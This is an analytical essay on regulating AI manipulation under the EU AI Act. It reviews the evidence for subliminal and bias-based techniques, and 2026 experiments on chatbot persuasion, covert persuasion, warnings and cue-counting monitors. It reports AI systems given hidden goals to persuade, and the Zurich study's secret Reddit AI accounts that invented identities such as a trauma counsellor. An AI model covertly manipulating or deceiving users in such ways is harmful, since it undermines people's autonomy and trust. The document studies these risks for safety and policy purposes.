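- Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Regulators should consider how severe, widespread and lasting it is, whether it can be reversed, and how vulnerable the victims are.

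The ban applies only if a practice meets all the conditions and there is a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. Despite the word "purposefully", it can apply to a company that never intended to manipulate anyone, unless the result was incidental and the company had taken suitable precautions.

Article 5 therefore combines the two approaches, banning a system only if it uses a listed technique and has the specified effect. If flashed images influence nobody, a company that uses them can't have materially distorted anyone's behaviour, so listing an ineffective technique does little legal harm. The more important gap is that the ban doesn't cover a chatbot that changes many people's decisions through open and accurate argument, even if some of those decisions turn out badly.

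Findings about bias matter most in deciding whether a practice is "manipulative". A regulator who accused a company of exploiting loss aversion would have to show that doing so substantially changed people's decisions. Representative surveys suggest that about half of Americans aren't loss averse, so the average loss aversion reported in textbooks would be weak evidence that it did.

### Eight techniques and their replication records

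While the Act was still in draft, Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann (2024), in *Regulating AI*, listed eight techniques so that developers, auditors and lawyers could recognise manipulation. They took the three subliminal techniques that appeared most often in recent review articles and added five manipulative techniques from classic research on biases. For most of the techniques, they described how an AI system might use them or already does. Frequent mention in reviews is weak evidence that a technique works, so the table gives each technique's replication record.

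| Technique | Possible use by AI | Replication record |
|---|---|---|
| Tachistoscopic presentation: words or images flashed too briefly to notice | Timing each flash to suit one user | The famous cinema study was a hoax; laboratory effects are weak and brief |
| Masked stimuli: messages hidden under other sounds or images | Choosing a hidden message for each user | No good evidence of lasting influence |
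| Conceptual priming: cues that bring an idea to mind | Trying many cues and keeping those that get results | None of 52 independent replications of social priming succeeded |
| Representativeness: judging likelihood by resemblance to a stereotype | Feeds that confirm a user's stereotypes | Replicates in puzzles such as the Linda problem; error rates vary widely |
| Availability: judging likelihood by how easily examples come to mind | Showing the same risk or product repeatedly | People do misjudge risks; psychologists dispute the reason |
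| Anchoring: moving estimates towards a number just considered | Personalised starting prices | Very reliable in direct questions; incidental numbers had almost no effect |
| Status quo bias: sticking with the current state of affairs | Automatically queuing a driver's next ride | Defaults have large effects at first; long-run effects can be small |
| Social conformity: going along with a group | Several AI systems giving the same advice | Replicates; strength varies by country, period and task |

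In the 1957 cinema study, the market researcher James Vicary claimed to have raised popcorn sales by 57.7% by flashing "Drink Coca-Cola" and "Eat popcorn" during a film, for 1/3,000 of a second at a time. The evidence about masked sounds is better. In 1991 the psychologist Anthony Greenwald and his colleagues gave people self-help tapes with hidden messages meant to improve memory or self-esteem, and secretly swapped half of the labels. The hidden messages had no effect of their own, though many people believed they had improved in whatever way the label promised.

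Zhong and colleagues acknowledge these doubts and the failed replications of priming. But they keep all three subliminal techniques because AI might make them work, by learning each user's threshold of perception and testing cues on huge numbers of people. Personalisation, however, can only strengthen an effect that exists. Argyle (2025) found that tailoring ordinary political messages to the recipient made them little more persuasive than a single generic message, even though people can see such messages and they do change minds.

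The five manipulative techniques have a better record, but some of the proposed uses go well beyond the experiments. For example, anchoring studies are about numbers, but Zhong and colleagues suggest that the first viewpoint in a news feed could act as an anchor for everything after it. Evidence that people misjudge the distance to New York doesn't show this, and the Linda problem doesn't show that recommendation systems create echo chambers. The Uber example, in which drivers receive their next ride before the current one ends, is much closer to the evidence because a queued ride is a default.

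Random error may also explain part of the evidence for availability. People tend to overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones, and the usual explanation is that the news covers plane crashes more than heart disease. But anyone who guesses with some random error will tend to show the same pattern for very rare and very common causes, whatever the news covers.

### Drop "subliminal" or widen it?

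Critics of the draft Act drew opposite conclusions from the weak evidence for subliminal influence. In *EU's AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic*, a commentary for a technology think tank, Grady (2022) argued against the ban. Grady cited the cinema hoax, a 2004 meta-analysis that found no significant effect, and later research in which subliminal cues at best prompted people to do what they already intended. Grady added that thresholds of perception vary too much between people for a law to set one. Grady would have allowed AI systems that use subliminal techniques, but required companies to assess and monitor any that hid the technique from users.

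Grady also warned that a ban would block useful products, such as a dieting device whose imperceptible vibrations reduce hunger. That argument is hard to reconcile with the others, because if subliminal signals can't change behaviour, the device won't work and Europe would lose little by banning it.

Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues (2023), in *What Is a Subliminal Technique?*, accept much of the same science. They describe the effects of subliminal stimuli as weak, if they exist at all, and report that traces tend to disappear within a tenth of a second. They conclude that the definition should be broader, so that a technique counts as subliminal if a person is likely to be unaware of the attempt to influence them, of how it works, or of its effects on their decisions and values. An advertisement matched to someone's personality would count, as would search results arranged to favour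 one candidate, even though the message itself is visible.

This definition covers much ordinary marketing, since few people know how companies tested and refined the advertisements they see. Bermúdez and colleagues reply that the ban would still apply only where the technique distorts behaviour and causes harm. That answer is sound, but it makes the ban depend mostly on evidence of effect and harm, and the evidence for some of their examples is uncertain. One example is a message telling Uber drivers that they are $6 short of a $40 target, which makes stopping feel like a loss. They treat it as established that losses motivate people more than gains. In field experiments on workplace bonuses, however, framing the bonus as a possible loss raised productivity by only 0.02 standard deviations.

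Lawmakers partly settled the argument in the final law by keeping the word "subliminal" and adding manipulative and deceptive techniques. Regulators therefore no longer need to interpret "subliminal" broadly to cover hidden influence, and Grady's objection now applies to only one of the three categories.

### Measuring what people believe and do

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind measured both techniques and effects in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two health supplements. About a third then read cards that argued for one side. The rest discussed the topic with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them. The researchers told the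 model not to deceive people or invent facts in one version, and to use specific manipulative cues in the other.

Afterwards, participants gave their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, so nobody lost money on a bad investment or took a harmful pill.

A language model searched the replies about public policy for eight of the cues, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false urgency and attacks on other groups. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they had given the model writing the replies only a goal.

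The changes in belief and behaviour look quite different. The table gives the percentage of people with each outcome. The rows on switching include only people who initially opposed the side the cards or the model argued for.

| Outcome | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to use manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Gave bonus money to a cause | 12% | 15% | 15% |
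| Switched their preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Invested bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Switched their preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Gave up bonus money for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In conversations about public policy, the instruction to manipulate more than tripled the rate of cues but raised switching by only about 3 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. A safety team that counted cues would have judged one version of the chatbot far more dangerous than the other, although people responded to both in much the same way. The instruction did make a clear difference in conversations about supplements, but the researchers had not counted cues in those.

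Individual cues were no better at predicting how much people changed their minds. People changed their minds less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in conversations that attacked other groups or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are only correlations. The model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

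Counting cues is also difficult. The judging model was right 95% of the time on clear examples, but on harder ones it matched people's labels only 57% of the time. Simulated participants also gave misleading results. When another language model played the participant, cues appeared in 64.5% and 22.3% of Gemini's replies, more than twice the rates with real people.

Outcome measures also have weaknesses. The result depends on what researchers compare the chatbot with. The supplement cards looked like reviews by other users and were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain why the AI did poorly on that topic. Results in India also usually differed from those in Britain and the United States, so a chatbot that passes in one country may fail in another.

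### Persuasion that appears on no list

AI may persuade people mainly by giving them a lot of information. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in conversations about British policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters who had helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the debaters shifted people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more. In a separate test, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

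The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, its effect fell by about 30% and it lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching.

None of this requires a cognitive bias, and supplying accurate facts is close to the opposite of manipulation. A list of forbidden techniques would miss the source of the AI's advantage. Testing outcomes led directly to a possible safeguard, a cap on the length of answers, but this has a drawback because people also want long answers when they aren't discussing politics.

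Other outcome tests also show that AI persuades well once a conversation has begun. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people. These results don't establish how much AI persuades people in everyday use, because people seldom ask a chatbot to argue with them about politics.

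In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and paid 3,160 people to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they secretly instructed it to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants had an unmodified chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation.

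| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a monthly payment of $1,500 | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for the shift in support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The 1-point shift can't be distinguished from no effect. The main reason seems to be lack of opportunity. The researchers had chosen a topic that comes up easily, basic income, and after the first five weeks they added economic news and suggested questions to encourage people to discuss it. Even so, basic income never came up in conversation for 40% of the covert group. If all the change occurred among the other 60%, their average shift was about 0.057 standard deviations, still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

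The comparison slightly favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect as soon as it ended. In a side experiment on social media, they paid people to discuss the assigned topic, and an effect of 0.168 had fallen to 0.101 three weeks later. The open conversation would still have a much larger effect than covert persuasion after a similar decline.

This gives regulators a reason to worry less about hidden arguments in everyday chats and more about systems designed to start persuasive conversations. Velez and colleagues point out that open persuasion is also easier to regulate and more likely to annoy customers.

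### What outcome tests miss

An average effect can hide large effects on a few people. An average shift of 0.034 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that one person in 30 moved by a full standard deviation and nobody else moved. Serious harm may be rarer still. If a chatbot badly harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 users has a 74% chance of including no victims, yet the same chatbot would badly harm 10,000 people if it had 100 million users. Akbulut and colleagues leave the manipulation of vulnerable people to future research. The most direct test would be unethical because it would expose such people to a system designed to exploit them.

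Complaints, medical reports and records of real conversations are better sources than trials for harm this rare. They include the people a trial is likely to miss, though they don't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

Slow effects are also hard to detect. If covert persuasion added up steadily at the rate in the eight-week experiment, the shift after a year would be about 0.22 standard deviations, more than half the shift from the open conversation. The weekly surveys showed no sign of such growth, but each survey's margin of error was about as large as the whole eight-week effect. A developer could keep a small group of users on an older version of the chatbot and compare the groups every few months, though this would show only the effect of changes between versions.

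Some conduct is wrong even if it changes nobody's mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The accounts guessed users' age, ethnicity and politics from their past posts, and invented identities, including a trauma counsellor. Reddit's chief legal officer called the researchers' conduct "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", a judgement that didn't depend on how many people the accounts had persuaded.

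In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found invented or adopted identities in 42.9% and cues for the availability heuristic in 43.8%. Only the use of such identities is clearly wrong. A cue for availability can be just a vivid example, which honest people also use, and Jaidka and Ahmed did not measure whether the cues influenced anyone.

A list of forbidden techniques works best for techniques that are objectionable in themselves. For example, a chatbot that pretends to be a trauma counsellor is lying, and a rule against that can be justified without evidence from psychology. A rule against using anchors does require such evidence, because a starting price is objectionable only if it distorts people's judgement.

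### Warnings, prebunking and accuracy prompts

Safeguards can also help people protect themselves. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing users towards risky financial decisions. About half of the participants saw a warning after the chatbot's third reply. From then on, they also saw tags on replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and could open an explanation of each tactic.

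People without warnings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.3 points for those with warnings (d = 0.50). People with warnings also trusted the chatbot's intentions much less.

This is close to a best case, because the interface identified the chatbot's tactics from the chatbot's own plan, which a real manipulator wouldn't supply. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics from the text of 100 replies, they agreed with each other only moderately, and a language model's answers hardly matched theirs.

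The experiment also doesn't show that naming the tactics helped. No group saw a simple notice that the chatbot might be manipulative, and suspicion alone could have produced much of the effect. If it did, the warning would work even if the list of tactics were wrong, which would reassure a developer who doubts the psychology. The experiment didn't include an honest chatbot either, so it can't show how often such warnings would make people reject good advice.

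A label that reveals only a message's source seems to do much less. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which policy messages were equally persuasive whether they were labeled as written by AI or by a human expert. Most participants believed the label, but knowing that a machine wrote an argument gives people no particular reason to think it is bad.

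Prebunking, which psychologists also call inoculation, warns people about misleading arguments before they meet them, often by showing a weakened example. In an older meta-analysis that Smith and colleagues used to plan their experiment, the effect of such methods on resistance to persuasion was d = 0.35 to 0.43. In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues tested short videos about techniques such as scapegoating and false choices. In a field study with 22,632 YouTube users, people who had seen a video were about 5 percentage points more likely to recognise the technique.

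People can recognise a persuasion technique and still be swayed by it. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed studies of prebunking games in 2023 and concluded that the games made players more likely to call any headline false, but no better at telling true news from false. Misinformation researchers still dispute how far this criticism applies to prebunking in general, but it means developers need to test safeguards on honest messages as well as manipulative ones.

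Accuracy prompts ask people to judge whether one headline is accurate, in the hope that they will keep thinking about accuracy when they decide what to share. In 2020 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported that a prompt nearly tripled the gap between people's willingness to share true and false headlines about COVID-19. When SCORE tried to replicate this finding, the first 701 participants showed no effect. With 1,583 participants, the effect was significant but small. The gap was d = 0.14 with the prompt and 0.10 without it.

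The original researchers later pooled 20 of their own experiments, with 26,863 participants, and found that prompts reduced people's willingness to share false headlines by about 10%. This is much less than the first result suggested, but prompts may still be worth using because they take almost no effort to add. The experiments tested whether people would share headlines, not whether they could resist a chatbot that replies to every objection.

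### The backfire effect

For several years many people thought that correcting a false belief could strengthen it. In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read a correction about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq became more likely to believe the weapons had existed. The share who believed this rose from about a third to nearly two-thirds, but the experiment included only a few dozen conservatives.

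Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for this backfire effect in 2019 with more than 10,000 participants and 52 political issues, and found no correction that produced it. On average, people's beliefs moved towards the facts, even when the facts were unwelcome. Nyhan and Reifler then joined Wood and Porter to study corrections of false claims by Donald Trump. The corrections made his supporters' beliefs more accurate but hardly changed their opinion of him.

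Experiments with AI also suggest that backfire is not the normal response to contradiction, though a few people may still come to hold their views more strongly. In the open conversation about basic income, the AI argued against what each person already thought, and people moved towards the other side. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with a chatbot lowered people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days, and found no sign that the conversations strengthened those views.

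### The cost of each mistake

Since the evidence on most techniques is uncertain, a developer or regulator has to compare two possible mistakes: guarding against an effect that isn't real, and ignoring one that is. A safeguard is worthwhile if:

chance that the effect is real × harm the safeguard would then prevent > cost of the safeguard

Weak evidence that a persuasion technique works can justify a cheap safeguard but not an expensive one. Suppose a ban on flashed images would cost companies €1 million a year in checks and would prevent €50 million of harm if such images worked. The ban is worth having if there is more than a 2% chance that they do. If a safeguard against another technique would cost €30 million and prevent the same amount of harm, the chance would have to be above 60%. The threshold is lower when the harm is severe or irreversible, or when there are many users.

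Guarding against an effect that isn't real wastes effort on checks and can create false confidence. A company that has proved its videos contain no hidden images may believe it has dealt with manipulation, while its chatbot changes people's minds in open conversation. The safeguard can also do direct harm. A developer who believed in the backfire effect might stop a chatbot from correcting false beliefs about vaccines, leaving users with beliefs that a correction could have changed.

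Warnings do similar harm when they appear in honest conversations. Suppose one conversation in 100 is manipulative, and a detector flags 80% of manipulative conversations and 10% of honest ones. In 1,000 conversations, it will correctly flag 8 and wrongly flag 99. If a warning makes people resist good advice as much as bad, and both kinds of advice matter equally, the false alarms do about 12 times as much harm as the correct warnings do good. If one conversation in four were manipulative, as might happen on a website that attracts investment scams, the same detector would correctly flag 200 and wrongly flag 75, and the warnings would do more good than harm.
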